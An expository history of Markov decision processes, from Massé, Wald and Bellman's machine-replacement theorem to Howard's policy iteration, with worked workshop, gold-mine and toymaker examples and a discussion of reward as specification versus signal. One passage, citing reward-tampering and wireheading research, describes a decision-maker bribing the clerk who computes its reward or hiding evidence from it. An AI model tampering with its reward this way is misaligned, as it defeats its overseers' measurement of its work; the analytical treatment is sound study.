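# The origins of Markov decision processes and how reward came to be treated as a signal

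## What a Markov decision process is, and what "reward" can mean in it

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a person or program making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. At each step, the decision-maker observes the state of a system, chooses an action, and receives a reward or penalty. The system then moves, partly by chance, to a new state, and the next decision starts from there. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to help run organisations, apply the model to stock levels, queues and maintenance. Control engineers use it to steer physical equipment. It is also the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn how to act by trial and error.

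Operations research and reinforcement learning share most of their equations, which makes it easy to overlook that they do not always mean the same thing by "reward". An operations researcher usually specifies the reward as part of the problem. In reinforcement learning, it is more often a number the learner receives from outside at each step, without necessarily knowing the rule that produces it.

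### The parts of the model

*Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) fully specifies the model with five components: a planning horizon, a set of states, a set of actions for each state, transition probabilities and rewards.

The *horizon* is the number of decisions to come, which may be finite or unlimited. A *state* is the information about the system that matters for what happens next, such as the number of items in a warehouse. An *action* is a choice open to the decision-maker in that state. The *transition probability* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ at the next step.

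"Markov" means that the chance of reaching each possible next state depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, treats this condition as a restriction on the state rather than on the process. If a machine's age affects its chance of failing, the state has to include its age.

The *reward function* assigns a number to a state, an action or a transition. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so that minimising costs and maximising rewards are the same task. Where the reward depends on the state the system reaches next, one can average over the possibilities and work with the expected reward of each action:

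$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s,a,s')$$

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule for which action to take in each state. It is no part of the model; it is what somebody solving the model wants to find. To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does over time, and the usual measure is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

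Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, one unit of reward at the next step is worth 0.95 of a unit now. When rewards are money, this is ordinary accounting. Puterman and Chan give a second interpretation for rewards that are not money, in which the decision-maker does not discount but the process stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The expected total is the same. Discounting also keeps the total finite, because if no reward is larger than $M$ in size, an endless stream of them cannot add up to more than $M/(1-\gamma)$. A policy that is best when $\gamma$ is 0.9 may not be best when it is 0.3, so whoever poses the problem has to choose $\gamma$ as well as the rewards.

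The *value function* $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. It looks hard to calculate, because it takes in every possible future. The *Bellman equation* makes it manageable. For a policy that takes action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$,

$$v_\pi(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, v_\pi(s')$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The equation holds because the return is the first reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step onward. Each state has one such equation, so a model with ten states gives ten equations in ten unknowns.

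For the best possible policy, the decision-maker takes whichever action makes the right-hand side largest:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_*(s') \Big]$$

With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, this equation has exactly one solution. A decision-maker who has that solution can act well by looking only one step ahead, because the values already include later rewards. Choosing at random among actions gives no advantage because, as Puterman and Chan point out, a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

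### A machine that wears out

A small example has all these parts. A workshop owns one machine, which is either good or worn. Running a good machine costs nothing but wears it out half the time. Running a worn machine costs 2 and leaves it worn. Replacing a worn machine costs 3 and provides a good one for the next stage.

| State | Action | Cost | State at the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 0 | Good or worn, with probability 0.5 each |
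| Worn | Run | 2 | Worn |
| Worn | Replace | 3 | Good |

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a policy of never replacing the machine, the workshop pays 2 at every stage forever once the machine is worn. The Bellman equation for a worn machine is then $v(\text{worn}) = -2 + 0.9\,v(\text{worn})$, which gives −20. For a good machine it is $v(\text{good}) = 0 + 0.9\,[0.5\,v(\text{good}) + 0.5 \times (-20)]$, which gives about −16.4. Under this policy, a good machine is therefore worth about 3.6 more than a worn one.

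That evaluates one policy. To find the best one, we compare the value of keeping a worn machine, $-2 + 0.9\,v_*(\text{worn})$, with the value of replacing it, $-3 + 0.9\,v_*(\text{good})$. At this discount factor the second is larger, so the workshop should replace the machine as soon as it wears out.

### The same costs as a specification and as a signal

The cost column of the table can belong to two quite different situations.

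In one reading of the reward table, the workshop's owner wrote it. The figures show what matters to the owner and how much. A stage with a worn machine, for example, is two-thirds as bad as paying for a new one. The figures hold before anything has happened, so the owner, or a consultant with a copy of the table, can work out what to do before the machine has run once. Here reward is a *specification*, a function that whoever poses the problem sets to say which behaviour is better.

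In the other situation, a manager runs the workshop without having seen the table. The manager can see whether the machine is good or worn, and after each stage gets a bill for 0, 2 or 3. The manager learns about costs only from these bills. This is reward as *signal*, a number that the decision-maker receives while acting, from a function it doesn't have to know.

The optimal policy is the same for both. In the Bellman equation for the best policy the reward appears only as $r(s,a)$, its expected amount, and nothing in the equation depends on how anybody comes to know that amount. The bills may even vary. If running a worn machine brought a bill of 1 or of 3 with equal chance, the expected cost would still be 2, and so would the entry in the equation. (A workshop that dreaded large bills more than it welcomed small ones would be another matter, but the usual theory assumes a decision-maker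 who cares only about the expected total.)

The manager can also find that policy by using *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state and corrects it after every reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) states the standard guarantee that Q-learning with a separate entry for each pair of state and action converges to an optimal policy in the limit, as long as the learner tries every pair infinitely often. A manager who has never replaced a machine has never seen the bill for 3 and can only discover that replacement is worth it by paying for one, while the owner does not need to try it.

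The owner and the manager also need to remember different things. Puterman and Chan leave past rewards out of the decision-maker's history because anyone who has the reward function and a record of past states and actions can work out what the rewards were. The owner can therefore discard old bills, but the manager needs them as the only evidence of what the reward function is. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show this difference in two diagrams, with arrows for what causes what and for what the decision-maker can see. When the reward function is known, each action depends only on the current state, but when it is unknown, later actions also depend on earlier states, actions and rewards, because these are evidence about the function.

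Not knowing the costs is different from not knowing how the machine behaves. A manager could have the full table of costs and still not know that the chance of wear is one half. Reinforcement learning commonly assumes that the learner knows neither. Toro Icarte and colleagues find this assumption more natural for the transition probabilities, which may well be unknown to everyone, than for the reward function, which someone usually knows because somebody had to write it.

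### Four questions about any reward

Many arrangements are possible between the owner with the table and the manager with the bills, and the word "reward" alone does not show which one an author means. They differ mainly in who sets the reward function, who computes the number, what the decision-maker knows of it, and what would count as an error in it.

The owner sets the function in the workshop. Someone also sets it in software, though this may be easy to miss because the learner's "environment" supplies the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that artificial agents do not perceive reward by nature, and someone must program it, even for an agent that acts in the physical world. Several people can set the function together, without writing a formula. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a common practice in which people choose between pairs of outcomes,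 engineers fit a neural network to predict the choices, and the fitted network then yields a reward function. Both groups helped set that function, though neither could write it out.

Defining a reward function and computing its output are separate jobs, often done by different parties. Everitt and colleagues describe a *reward process*, which typically contains a reward function running as a program on some computer and a mechanism that collects data for it. Textbooks are not always consistent about who does what. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) assumes when defining an MDP that the environment "sends out a reward signal", but a diagram a few pages earlier has the agent compute rewards internally by comparing its state with its goal. A later section has the user define the reward function. The user could do so in either case, but the first two descriptions disagree about where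 the reward is computed. Sutton and Barto's chapter draws the line between agent and environment according to what the agent controls. Even a reward computed inside a robot's body counts as external to the agent, because the agent must not be able to change it at will.

The owner and the manager are the two ends of a range in how much a decision-maker knows about the reward function. An agent may only be able to query the function for its present situation, which Toro Icarte and colleagues describe as the typical case, or it may be able to see the function's code. In one of their examples, an agent in a small simulated office earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to a desk without stepping on the decorations. An agent that receives only the number has to complete the whole sequence by chance before it learns anything. An agent that can read the function knows from the start that the task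 has two stages, fetching and delivering, and in their experiments this kind of access let agents learn from less experience. Knowing the function does not make the problem easy. Sutton and Barto compare it to Rubik's cube, which a person may be unable to solve despite knowing exactly how it works.

The question about error is the hardest because an MDP has no notion of a wrong reward. The reward function is given, and the optimal policy is optimal for that function, whatever it is. A reward can be wrong only by comparison with something outside the model, and in the workshop there are two things it could be compared with.

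Suppose the owner forgot that scrapping the old machine costs another 3. The bills then match the table, but the table misstates the owner's interests. With the full price of 6 in the table, the best policy at a discount factor of 0.9 would be to keep the worn machine running for good, so a manager who follows the bills and replaces it makes the wrong choice. Now suppose the table is right, but the clerk enters 1 on the bills wherever the table has 2. This error also reverses the policy. A manager who learns from these bills will come to leave the worn machine running, at a discounted cost of 10 according to the bills and 20 according to the table.

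Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that reinforcement learning texts differ on whether the reward function and the reward signal are the same thing. Some treat them as identical, which leaves no room for the clerk's mistake. Others treat the signal as limited, perhaps distorted, information about a "true reward function" that defines the real goals. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* belongs to the second group. Its true reward function represents the designer's preferences, and the agent does not know this function and optimises a proxy instead.

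The manager might also interfere with the bills by bribing the clerk or by hiding the worn parts before the clerk arrives. Everitt and colleagues classify the first as tampering with the reward function and the second as tampering with the information that goes into it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes a reward function that correctly measures the wrong thing from interference with the measurement, and recommends a different remedy for each. The owner who forgot the scrapping cost needs a better table, but if the manager can reach the clerk, the owner needs to keep them apart, because a better table won't prevent the interference.

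## Bellman's machine-replacement problem, 1957

The people who first worked on Markov decision problems had a system that changed partly by chance and a client who could say what the outcomes would cost, and they had to work out in advance what the client should do. Richard Bellman, an American mathematician, gave these problems their present name in 1957, in a paper about a machine that wears out. By then others had solved particular cases, mostly for governments at war or preparing for war. Each of them had to choose a number to minimise or maximise, and their choices differed a good deal.

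### Coal, samples and spare parts

In 1940 Pierre Massé, a French hydroelectric engineer, had to decide each month how much water to release from mountain reservoirs. The water generated electricity that would otherwise require coal, which the war had made very scarce. He could hold some back to save coal later, but if heavy rain filled the reservoir anyway, the surplus would be wasted. The decision was hardest at the end of summer, because about three autumns in four were wet, but a dry one could leave the network short of power.

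*Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization* (Klein, 2007) reconstructs the solution Massé published in 1944. Because coal had no market price, Massé counted in coal itself and tried to minimize expected consumption. Each month, the manager should keep releasing water as long as a little more would save more coal now than it could be expected to save if it stayed in the reservoir. To find what stored water was worth, Massé started from a future date and worked back month by month. His solution had to be a rule because the right amount to release in June depended on how much rain fell before then, which nobody could know in January.

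The statistician Abraham Wald worked on inspection for the American military during the Second World War. An inspector who always tests the same number of items from a batch wastes effort when the first few are enough to decide. In Wald's *sequential analysis*, the inspector decides after every item whether to accept the batch, reject it or test another. Each test has a cost (some tests destroy the item), but stopping early makes a wrong verdict more likely, so the inspector tries to minimise the combined cost of testing and error. The state is the evidence so far. According to Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick gave the problem a recursive form in 1948. In that form, the expected cost at any point is the lower of the cost of stopping now and the cost of testing one more item and then continuing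 as well as possible.

Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, took up the holding of stocks. Their policymaker pays $K$ to place an order of any size, $c$ to store a unit for one period, and a penalty $A$ whenever demand exceeds the stock. The rule of action has two numbers: when the stock has fallen to $s$ or below, order enough to bring it up to $S$, and otherwise order nothing. If $y$ is the present stock, $y'$ the stock one period later and $l(y)$ the expected loss in the current period, the total expected loss satisfies

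$$L(y) = l(y) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}[L(y')]$$

where $\alpha$ is a discount factor. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, written with losses. Arrow and colleagues chose the form of the rule first and then looked for the best $S$ and $s$, so their equation does not ask, for each level of stock, which order would be best. They learned of Massé's work only after finishing their own.

A business can read $K$ and $c$ off its accounts. The penalty $A$ is harder to estimate, especially for a navy or a hospital, and Arrow and colleagues admit that outside commerce one can estimate it only broadly. Some earlier writers had avoided it by fixing an acceptable probability of running out, but choosing that probability already involves some judgement of the damage, which the 1951 paper makes explicit. The paper also shows how to check a penalty by working out the shortage rate it implies. If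 a supply officer finds that rate absurd, the penalty is wrong. In a simpler version with one period and roughly normal demand, a penalty 100 times the cost of one more unit of stock implies accepting a shortage about 0.3 per cent of the time, and a penalty ten times that cost implies about 5 per cent.

The size of the penalty matters. Suppose demand follows an exponential distribution with an average of one unit a period, storage costs 1 a unit and an order costs 2. If the penalty is 100, the rule with the lowest long-run average loss is to reorder when stock falls to about 3.5 and fill up to 5.5. If the penalty is 10, those levels fall to about 1.2 and 3.2. An officer who misjudges the penalty by a factor of ten therefore holds over two periods' average demand too much or too little, and cannot detect the error from the mathematics.

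One of the paper's footnotes comes close to the modern practice of setting a reward for someone else to maximise. The head of a branch cannot tell how a decision will affect the whole organisation without knowing what the other branches are doing. Headquarters can solve this by issuing a list of "intrinsic prices", chosen so that each branch serves the whole by maximising its own net revenue at those prices. The branch still has the full price list, though, and calculates its net revenue itself.

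The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley approached sequential decisions through game theory in *Stochastic Games* (1953). In his model, two players each choose a move, and the current state and their moves determine how much one pays the other and the probabilities of the next state. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, describe this as the first general dynamic model of a game and credit Shapley with proving that such a game has a value when the players discount later payments. He required that play end with probability 1, as *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* notes. A chance of stopping at every step works like a discount factor, as in Puterman and Chan's second interpretation.

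If the second player in Shapley's game has only one possible move, the game becomes a decision problem for one person, an MDP. One can find the value of each state by starting with a guess for every state, working out the best result obtainable from one step followed by the guessed value of the next state, and repeating the calculation with the results as the new guesses. This method, *value iteration*, is still a standard way to solve an MDP. Shapley's work on games contained it as a special case four years before Bellman's paper on the machine, but people recognised this only later.

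### Why the Air Force wanted rules

Arrow and his co-authors wrote their paper at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, where Bellman also worked. RAND began in 1946 as an Air Force contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit organisation in 1948. Bellman spent his summers there from 1948 and joined full-time in 1952. He recalls in his autobiography that in 1949 he asked Ed Paxson of RAND what the organisation was interested in, and that Paxson suggested multistage decision processes. Dreyfus includes this passage in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*.

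An air force plans in stages. Before each mission, its commanders know which aircraft have survived and which targets remain, and they need to know what to do next. Knowing the total damage a perfect campaign would achieve helps them much less, and a proof that a best solution exists, which often satisfied mathematicians, does not help them at all. Klein traces Bellman's interest in policies to these needs and to the limits of early computers, which could often calculate an approximate rule more easily than the exact value of the best outcome.

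Bellman's best-known example from these years is about gold, and he included it in a survey of the subject, *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954). Somebody owns two mines, Anaconda with $x$ of gold and Bonanza with $y$, and one delicate machine. In Anaconda the machine extracts a fraction $r$ of the remaining gold with probability $p$, and otherwise breaks beyond repair and extracts nothing. In Bonanza the corresponding fraction and probability are $s$ and $q$. The owner wants the largest expected amount of gold before the machine breaks. If $f(x,y)$ is that amount, then

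$$f(x,y) = \max\big\{\, p\,[\,rx + f((1-r)x,\, y)\,],\;\; q\,[\,sy + f(x,\,(1-s)y)\,] \,\big\}$$

The unknown in this equation is a whole function, but the best decision is simple. The owner should use the machine in Anaconda when

$$\frac{p\,r\,x}{1-p} > \frac{q\,s\,y}{1-q}$$

and in Bonanza when the inequality runs the other way. Each side divides the gold expected from the next use by the chance of losing the machine. Suppose both mines hold 100, and the machine extracts a fifth of Anaconda's gold with probability 0.9 or half of Bonanza's with probability 0.6. Bonanza offers more at once, an expected 30 against 18. But the ratios are 75 for Bonanza and 180 for Anaconda, so the machine should go to Anaconda. Over two uses, Anaconda followed by Bonanza yields an expected 45, and the opposite order yields 40.8.

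Klein explains that Bellman developed the equation for a classified study of bombing in several strikes. The mines stood for two targets, the machine for an aircraft carrying an atomic bomb, and the gold for damage to the targets. RAND had to supply the numbers, and one of its sections was assigned to measure "military worth". By 1950, Paxson's group had calculated expected outcomes for more than 400,000 bomber configurations.

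These numbers depended on choices that someone could dispute. The bombing study gave an aircraft shot down just short of its target no credit for any damage its bomb might do there. The planners treated atomic bombs as free until the Atomic Energy Commission required a limit because there were so few. Klein, citing David Jardini's history of RAND, also reports that the Air Force strongly objected to how RAND's calculations left out the lives of aircrews or put a price on them. As the client, the Air Force was comparing the written objective with its own interests, much as the workshop's owner might notice a missing scrapping cost.

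Bellman called his approach *dynamic programming*. "Programming" was then a military word for planning. He later claimed that he chose the phrase in 1950 to hide his mathematics from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". The story cannot be quite right, because Bellman published a paper on "the theory of dynamic programming" in 1952 and Wilson did not take office until January 1953.

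### The principle of optimality

Calculating the yield of every possible policy would in theory find the best one, but there are soon too many policies to list. The workshop owner has a choice only when the machine is worn, yet over 50 stages there are $2^{50}$ ways, about a quadrillion, to decide in advance whether to run or replace a worn machine at each stage.

Bellman argues in his survey that this approach requires more information than necessary. To act well now, one only needs to know what to do in the present state, provided one will also act well later. He states this idea as the *principle of optimality*: whatever the starting state and first decision, the remaining decisions in an optimal policy must themselves form an optimal policy for the resulting state. If they did not, replacing them with better ones would improve the whole policy.

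The calculation therefore runs backwards. With one stage left, the owner compares the two costs directly. With two stages left, the owner adds the best expected cost of the last stage, which is already known, to each immediate cost and compares the totals. Each stage requires one comparison, so 50 stages require 50 comparisons.

This method works only if the objective splits into a present part and a future part, and the future part does not depend on how the machine reached its next state. Total cost splits this way. The choice of objective also affects what the state must include. If the owner instead wants the best chance of spending no more than 10 in total, the best decision for a worn machine depends on how much the owner has already spent, which the states "good" and "worn" do not include. The owner can still use the method by adding past spending to the state, but this creates many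 more states.

Bellman's colleague Oliver Gross complained that the principle was not rigorous. Bellman agreed and added that it was "not even precise". He thought a good principle should guide intuition. To get a theorem, he had to say exactly which processes he meant.

### The 1957 theorem

Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, did that for systems with a finite number of states. The RAND version is dated 18 April 1957 and has only eleven pages. It opens with a recurrence:

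$$f_N(i) = \max_q \Big[\, b_i(q) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_{ij}(q)\, f_{N-1}(j) \,\Big]$$

Here $i$ is the present state, $M$ the number of states and $q$ the decision. The function $b_i(q)$ is the immediate contribution of decision $q$ in state $i$, and $a_{ij}(q)$ is the probability that the system moves to state $j$. The value $f_N(i)$ is the best expected total with $N$ stages to go. Apart from notation, this is the Bellman equation for the best policy, with a fixed number of stages and no discounting.

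Without discounting the total usually grows forever as $N$ increases, and Bellman asks how fast. His answer needs some conditions. A best decision has to exist, which he secures by allowing either finitely many decisions or a continuous range of them within closed limits. No $b_i(q)$ may be negative, and for every decision rule at least one must be positive. The strongest condition is that every $a_{ij}(q)$ must be at least some fixed number $d$ greater than zero, so that any state can lead to any other in a single step, whatever anyone decides. Under these conditions,

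$$f_N(i) \sim N r \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The number $r$ is the same for every starting state, and it is the largest long-run average per stage that any fixed policy can achieve.

A modern reader could easily take $r$ to mean reward, as it usually does in today's notation, but the quantity in Bellman's paper that corresponds to a reward is $b_i(q)$. The word "reward" does not appear in the RAND text. In the earlier survey, Bellman called the overall result to be maximised the "return" of a policy.

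The proof starts with a single policy that the decision-maker never changes. Known results about Markov chains show that its expected total grows by a steady amount per stage in the long run. What is left after subtracting this steady growth settles down to a number $x_i$, which measures how good or bad a start state $i$ is. Bellman takes the policy with the largest average $r$. Its numbers satisfy

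$$r + x_i = b_i(q) + \sum_j a_{ij}(q)\, x_j$$

for every state $i$, where $q$ is the decision that this policy takes in that state.

He then shows that no other decision could make the right-hand side larger. Suppose one could, in some state. The system visits that state again and again from everywhere, since every transition has a probability of at least $d$, so the improvement there raises the long-run average from every starting point. The changed policy would have a larger average than $r$, which was supposed to be the largest. (Ronald Howard later made a practical algorithm, policy iteration, out of improving a policy in this way.)

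The last step is an induction. Let $k$ be large enough that $f_0(i)$ lies within $k$ of $x_i$ for every state $i$. If $f_N(i)$ lies within $k$ of $Nr + x_i$ for every state, then putting these bounds into the recurrence shows that $f_{N+1}(i)$ lies within $k$ of $(N+1)r + x_i$. The gap between $f_N(i)$ and $Nr$ therefore stays within a fixed bound for any number of stages, which is a stronger result than the theorem.

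The machine appears only in the last pages. The problem came from a study of industrial replacement by Stuart Dreyfus, Bellman's colleague at RAND, and it is more complicated than the workshop. The machine makes one item at a time and has $k$ parts that can fail. A failure may stop the machine, or it may go unnoticed and spoil an item. The probability that a part fails depends on how many items the machine has produced since someone last examined that part. The operator can keep producing, inspect a part, repair only the fault that has appeared, or fit new parts without looking. The state is the list of counts $(n_1, \dots, n_k)$, one for each part. With three parts and a hundred possible counts for each, there are a million states.

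Here $b_i(q)$ is the expected total cost of inspection and repair, defective items and breakdowns. Bellman therefore replaces the maximum in his recurrence with a minimum and looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost per item. His theorem is about maxima of nonnegative contributions, but it still applies because subtracting every cost from a large constant makes all the contributions positive without changing the best policy.

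The manufacturer's costs determine the function $b$, which an analyst uses to compute the policy before production starts. The operator then needs only the policy and the current counts. The operator doesn't need to be sent a number after each item, and the calculation doesn't use one. If the analyst has underestimated the cost of a breakdown, the policy will allow too many breakdowns until somebody compares the table with the accounts and calculates again. Arrow and colleagues had considered a policymaker who revises $S$ and $s$ as new demand figures come in. This is a kind of learning about how the system behaves, but the costs are already given.

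### The workshop over four stages

The workshop problem is small enough to solve by hand with Bellman's method. The costs and the chance of wear are as before, but there is no discounting, and nothing after the last stage counts.

With one stage left, a good machine costs 0. A worn one costs 2 to run and 3 to replace, and a new machine would arrive too late to be used, so the owner keeps the worn one. With two stages left, a good machine has an even chance of being good or worn at the last stage, so its expected cost is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Keeping a worn machine costs $2 + 2 = 4$ and replacing it costs $3 + 0 = 3$, so the owner replaces it. The same calculation gives the next two rows of the table.

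| Stages left | Cost from good | Worn: keep now | Worn: replace now | Best cost from worn | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Keep |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Replace |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Replace |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | Replace |

A worn start always costs 2 more than a good one, so replacing a worn machine is always cheaper by 1 than keeping it. Each extra stage adds exactly 1 to the cost from either state; from a good machine, this is half of the difference of 2. The average cost therefore tends to 1 per stage. The same result follows without the recurrence. A good machine lasts two stages on average, and replacing it then takes one stage and costs 3, so the owner spends an average of 3 every three stages.

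Bellman's theorem does not cover this example, because it requires every transition to have a positive probability. A worn machine that keeps running has no chance of being good at the next stage, and a machine just replaced has no chance of being worn. Bellman says that one can relax the condition considerably, for instance by requiring only that every state can lead to every other after some fixed number of steps. The example does not meet this weaker condition either, since a worn machine that nobody replaces stays worn. The limit still holds, as the table and the argument after it show.

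The condition has to rule out a system that is really two separate systems. If a factory were permanently tied to one of two suppliers, one costing 1 per stage and the other 4, no single average could describe it, because the average cost would depend on which supplier it started with. In the workshop, however, the owner can always pay to replace a worn machine with a good one.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals from the recurrence level off, and repeating the calculation becomes value iteration, as described for Shapley's games. Starting from zero for both states, the first three rounds give costs of 0, 0.9 and about 1.76 from a good machine, and 2, 3 and 3.81 from a worn one. Each round cuts the largest remaining error by at least a tenth, and the costs approach 9.31 and 11.38, well below the 16.4 and 20 for never replacing the machine. From the second round onward, the best decision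 is always to replace a worn machine, so it settles much sooner than the costs do.

Bellman's average can also be recovered from the discounted costs. Multiplying them by $1-\gamma$ converts each discounted total into a rate per stage, giving 0.93 and 1.14. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rates are 0.99 and 1.01, and as the factor approaches 1, both tend to Bellman's average of 1. Arrow and colleagues had used the same limit in 1951 to find an inventory rule that depends on neither the opening stock nor a discount factor. They thought a business could take its discount factor from the market rate of interest, but a non-profit agency would have to work out its own.

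## Howard's mail-order catalogue problem and the word "reward"

In the 1950s, the American retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company sold many of its goods through mailed catalogues. Each season it had to decide who should get one, because catalogues cost money to print and mail and some recipients ordered nothing. Ronald Howard, then a doctoral student in electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied this decision for Sears but could not publish the work because it was proprietary. He described it in a 1978 paper that the journal *Operations Research* reprinted as *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes* (Howard, 2002).

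Howard's model sorted customers into about 50 states, with a transition every season. The reward for a transition, under a given mailing policy, was the marginal profit from it minus the cost of the catalogues mailed. The transition probabilities came from the Addressograph, a system that printed addresses from metal plates. Special runs showed how customers had moved between states. Howard writes that the approach was feasible only because Sears had this system.

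Howard found the best policy by value iteration, for both discounted profit and average profit. The runs took a long time on vacuum-tube computers, but they were worth their cost. The resulting policy differed from the one Sears had been using. It also differed from the policy with the highest expected immediate return, because it took account of how a mailing would affect the customer's later states. The model predicted that catalogue profits would rise by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year.

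Sears tested the policy on its "test index", a selected set of customers whose purchases it monitored very carefully. The policy did well, and when Sears later applied it to all its customers, the results closely matched the predictions. The only source we have for this is Howard's recollection, which includes no table of results. When someone asked him in 1978 how to obtain the data, he said they were probably buried in the archives of Sears and the consulting firm Arthur D. Little.

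The test index could have revealed errors in the transition probabilities or profit estimates, but not whether Sears ought to want something other than profit. A retailer has less reason to dispute that objective than the Air Force had to dispute RAND's. The analysts calculated the reward for each transition before the policy went into use, so the people addressing the catalogues needed to know only which customer states to mail to.

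### Policy iteration

Value iteration can keep refining the values long after the best decisions have stopped changing, as it did for the workshop. The Sears runs made Howard suspect that one could go directly to the best policy. He worked on this for about six months under a Dr. Kimball and developed *policy iteration*. He presented it in his doctoral thesis, *Studies in discrete dynamic programming* (Howard, 1958), and then in a short book, *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (Howard, 1960).

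Bellman had published on the step-by-step improvement of policies in 1957, under the name "approximation in policy space", and the proof of his theorem of that year uses the same idea. A questioner in 1978 asked Howard whether he had known this work. Howard replied that he had not been aware of Bellman's ideas on policy iteration and was already writing his thesis in 1957. He added that Kimball, whom he calls his adviser, might have known of them and influenced him indirectly. (MIT's record of the thesis names a different adviser, Philip Morse.)

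The method starts with any policy at all. Suppose the aim is the highest average reward per stage, which Howard calls the *gain* and writes $g$. Let $q_i$ be the expected immediate reward in state $i$ under the policy's decision there, and $p_{ij}$ the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. To evaluate the policy, one solves

$$g + v_i = q_i + \sum_j p_{ij}\, v_j$$

with one equation for each state. This is the equation for a fixed policy from Bellman's proof in different letters. The numbers $v_i$ are *relative values*, which say how much better it is to start in one state than in another. Adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing, so one of them can be set to zero, and there are then as many unknowns as equations.

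The next step is to improve the policy. For each alternative $k$ in state $i$, one calculates

$$q_i^k + \sum_j p_{ij}^k\, v_j$$

using the relative values of the old policy, and picks the alternative with the largest result. If the old decision ties with another, it stays. The new decisions form a new policy, which one evaluates in turn. The calculation ends when two successive rounds give the same policy.

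Howard proves that this works in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* (Howard, 1964), for a more general model in which the time between transitions can vary. With equal stages the proof is short. Call the old policy A and the new one B, and let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which B's decision in state $i$ beats A's in the improvement step. Subtracting A's evaluation equation from B's gives

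$$(g^B - g^A) + (v_i^B - v_i^A) = \Delta_i + \sum_j p_{ij}^B\,(v_j^B - v_j^A)$$

This has the same form as the evaluation equation, with $\Delta_i$ where the reward was. The gain of any policy is the average of its immediate rewards, weighted by the share of time $\pi_i$ that the system spends in each state in the long run. The difference in gain is therefore the same kind of average:

$$g^B - g^A = \sum_i \pi_i^B\, \Delta_i$$

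The improvement step never picks a worse alternative, so no $\Delta_i$ is negative and the gain cannot fall. The gain rises whenever the step finds a better decision for a state that the system keeps returning to under B. Because there are finitely many policies, the gain can rise only a finite number of times.

The method also does not stop too early. Suppose it has stopped at policy A although some policy B has a higher gain. The last equation holds for any two policies, so $\Delta_i$ must be positive for at least one state $i$. But then the improvement step would have found a better decision in state $i$, and the method would not have stopped.

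This argument works only if each policy has the same long-run average from every starting state. Howard ensures this by assuming that, under any given policy, the system ends up in the same group of states wherever it starts. The workshop meets this condition but not Bellman's. A textbook supplement, *A Policy Improvement Algorithm* (Hillier, 2021), makes the stronger assumption that every state can eventually lead to every other.

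### The toymaker

Because the Sears work was confidential, Howard illustrated his book with invented examples. The main one is about a toymaker whose current toy is either in or out of favour with the public. Each week he decides whether to spend money to improve his chances for the following week. He can advertise to keep a popular toy in favour, or pay for research to find a better one if the current toy is out of favour.

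| State | Decision | Expected profit this week | Chance of being in favour next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | Do not advertise | 6 | 0.5 |
| In favour | Advertise | 4 | 0.8 |
| Out of favour | No research | −3 | 0.4 |
| Out of favour | Research | −5 | 0.7 |

A toymaker who looks only at the current week will never spend anything, since spending lowers that week's profit by 2 in either state. We can start policy iteration from there. With the relative value of being out of favour set to zero, the evaluation equations are

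$$g + v_1 = 6 + 0.5\,v_1, \qquad g = -3 + 0.4\,v_1$$

They give $v_1 = 10$ and $g = 1$. The toymaker earns an average of 1 a week, and having a toy in favour is worth 10 to him.

In the improvement step, when the product is in favour, not advertising scores $6 + 0.5 \times 10 = 11$ and advertising scores $4 + 0.8 \times 10 = 12$. When it is out of favour, not doing research scores $-3 + 0.4 \times 10 = 1$ and doing research scores $-5 + 0.7 \times 10 = 2$, so he should spend in both states. The equations for this second policy again give $v_1 = 10$, but the gain is now 2. Since the relative values have not changed, another improvement step would repeat the same comparisons, so the method stops.

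Spending an extra 2 raises his chance of having a toy in favour by 0.3, which is worth $0.3 \times 10 = 3$. Each week of spending therefore leaves him 1 better off, and his average profit is 1 plus the share of weeks in which he spends. If he only advertises, he spends in two weeks out of three and averages about 1.67. If he only does research, he spends in five weeks out of twelve and averages about 1.42.

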